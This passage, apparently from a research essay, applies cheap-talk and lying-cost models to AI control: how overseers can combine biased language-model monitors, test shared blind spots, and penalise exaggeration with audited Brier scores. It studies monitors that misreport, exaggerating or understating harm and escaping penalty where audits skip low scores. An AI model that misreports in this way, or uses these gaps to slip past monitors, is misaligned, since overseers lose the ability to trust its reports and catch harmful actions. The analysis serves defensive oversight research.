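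When the overseer has more than one thing to decide, the monitors don't need opposite biases. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when the unknown has several dimensions, two or more advisers can generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose an overseer has to decide how tightly to restrict an agent and how many staff hours to spend on it. One monitor is biased toward tighter restrictions but unbiased about staff hours, and another is biased toward more staff hours but unbiased about restrictions. The overseer can ask the first only about staff hours and the second only about restrictions. Battaglini's result requires perfectly informed advisers, as Migrow, Park and Squintani point out in their paper on political advisers.

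When information is imperfect, however, adding a second adviser can make the first less honest. In the model that Migrow and colleagues use, an adviser has one piece of yes-or-no evidence and reports it honestly if the report moves the decision by at least twice the adviser's bias. If the report moves the decision less than that, the adviser gains by exaggerating, because there is little risk of pushing the decision too far. If the leader and a single adviser each have one equally good piece of evidence, the report moves the decision by 0.25, and the adviser is honest up to a bias of 0.125. A second adviser with equally good evidence cuts that movement to 0.2 and the limit to 0.1, so a first adviser with a bias of 0.11 would no longer be honest.

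### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The value of a second monitor also depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 4% of harmful actions get past both. But if there is a shared blind spot, 10% of harmful actions that neither can recognise, and their other misses are independent, about 11% get past both. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would never bring that figure below 10%.

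Overseers have some reason to worry about this, because in experiments by Gupta and colleagues and by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, several language models all became more lenient when their context changed. Models that shift together could still miss different actions. Even so, a shared shift weakens the case for paired monitors, because two monitors that started on opposite sides of the overseer's threshold could end up on the same side.

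An overseer who wants monitors with opposite biases should probably use different models rather than run one model with strict instructions and again with lenient ones. Running one model both ways would show only whether the evidence is weak, middling or strong, which amounts to a coarse score from a single monitor, and both runs would miss whatever the model can't detect. The overseer can test a pair of different models by planting harmful actions and counting how many both miss. If each model misses 20 of 100 planted actions and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same actions. If both miss the same 15, that would suggest the second model adds little.

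### Making exaggeration costly

Cheap talk loses so much information because the sender can exaggerate without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the sender's claim and the truth. Mild cases then each get their own score, so the overseer can tell them apart, but the most severe cases still share the top of the scale.

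Suppose the monitor wants responses 0.1 too strong, and a report that differs from the true severity by e costs it k × e². If the overseer would believe a slightly higher score, the monitor's gain from raising it is proportional to its bias, b. The added cost is proportional to k × e, so it grows with the exaggeration already in the score. The two balance when

e = b / k.

With k = 1, the monitor exaggerates by a nearly constant 0.1 when the severity is above about 0.2, and by less at the very bottom of the scale. The overseer can subtract this amount, because the monitor would lose more than it gained by exaggerating further in response.

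The monitor would do better if it could commit to reporting the truth, because it is penalized for exaggerating and the exaggeration doesn't mislead the overseer. Without that commitment, the overseer would still subtract 0.1 from a truthful report and respond too weakly.

The correction stops working once the monitor's scores reach the top of the scale. In this example, every case with a severity above about 0.86 gets a score of 1, so the overseer can't tell those cases apart. The overseer's average loss is still only about 0.0002, compared with 0.0087 under capped authority. Kartik finds that communication can work better than handing over the decision, however large the conflict, as long as the penalty for lying isn't too small. If the penalty for exaggeration is only a tenth as large (k = 0.1), the overseer can tell cases apart only in about the lowest third of the scale.

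If a monitor is biased against raising alarms, its scores bunch together at 0 instead. This is worse when harm is rare, because nearly all of an agent's actions fall at that end of the scale.

### What could count as a cost to a monitor

Kartik lists three things that discourage people from misreporting: penalties after an audit, the effort of faking evidence, and a dislike of lying. A fine doesn't deter a language model, so an audit has to lead to something that changes the monitor's behaviour. Developers can deduct reward during training, or overseers can replace monitors whose scores turn out to be wrong.

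For scores that are probabilities, the Brier score provides a suitable penalty. After an audit, the developer sets the outcome to 1 if the case was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between the score and the outcome. If the true probability is p and the monitor reports q, the average penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on the report. It is zero for an honest report and grows with the square of any exaggeration, like the penalty in the example above. If developers audit a random 5% of cases and multiply the penalty by 20, the average penalty for exaggerating is the same as if they audited every case. But training becomes noisier, because the penalties come from only a few cases.

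The audits must include cases with low scores. If overseers check only the cases they investigate anyway, a monitor that is reluctant to raise alarms can understate harm without penalty. The audits must also be able to establish the truth, because a monitor faces no penalty for exaggerating when even a careful human reviewer can't determine how harmful an action is.

Requiring a monitor to support each score with lines quoted from the agent's log may make evidence harder to fake, because a simple program can check the quotes against the log. This discourages invention more than exaggeration, since a monitor can quote a harmless line accurately and still describe it as sinister. When Yang and colleagues required quotations, one of their monitors raised many more false alarms.

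The language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* exaggerated by a steady amount even with no penalty, which would fit a dislike of lying, but they might not keep to that amount once a reader began subtracting it. Threatening a monitor with penalties in its instructions is also risky. When Gupta and colleagues warned judges about consequences, the judges often changed their verdicts in a direction the researchers hadn't expected.
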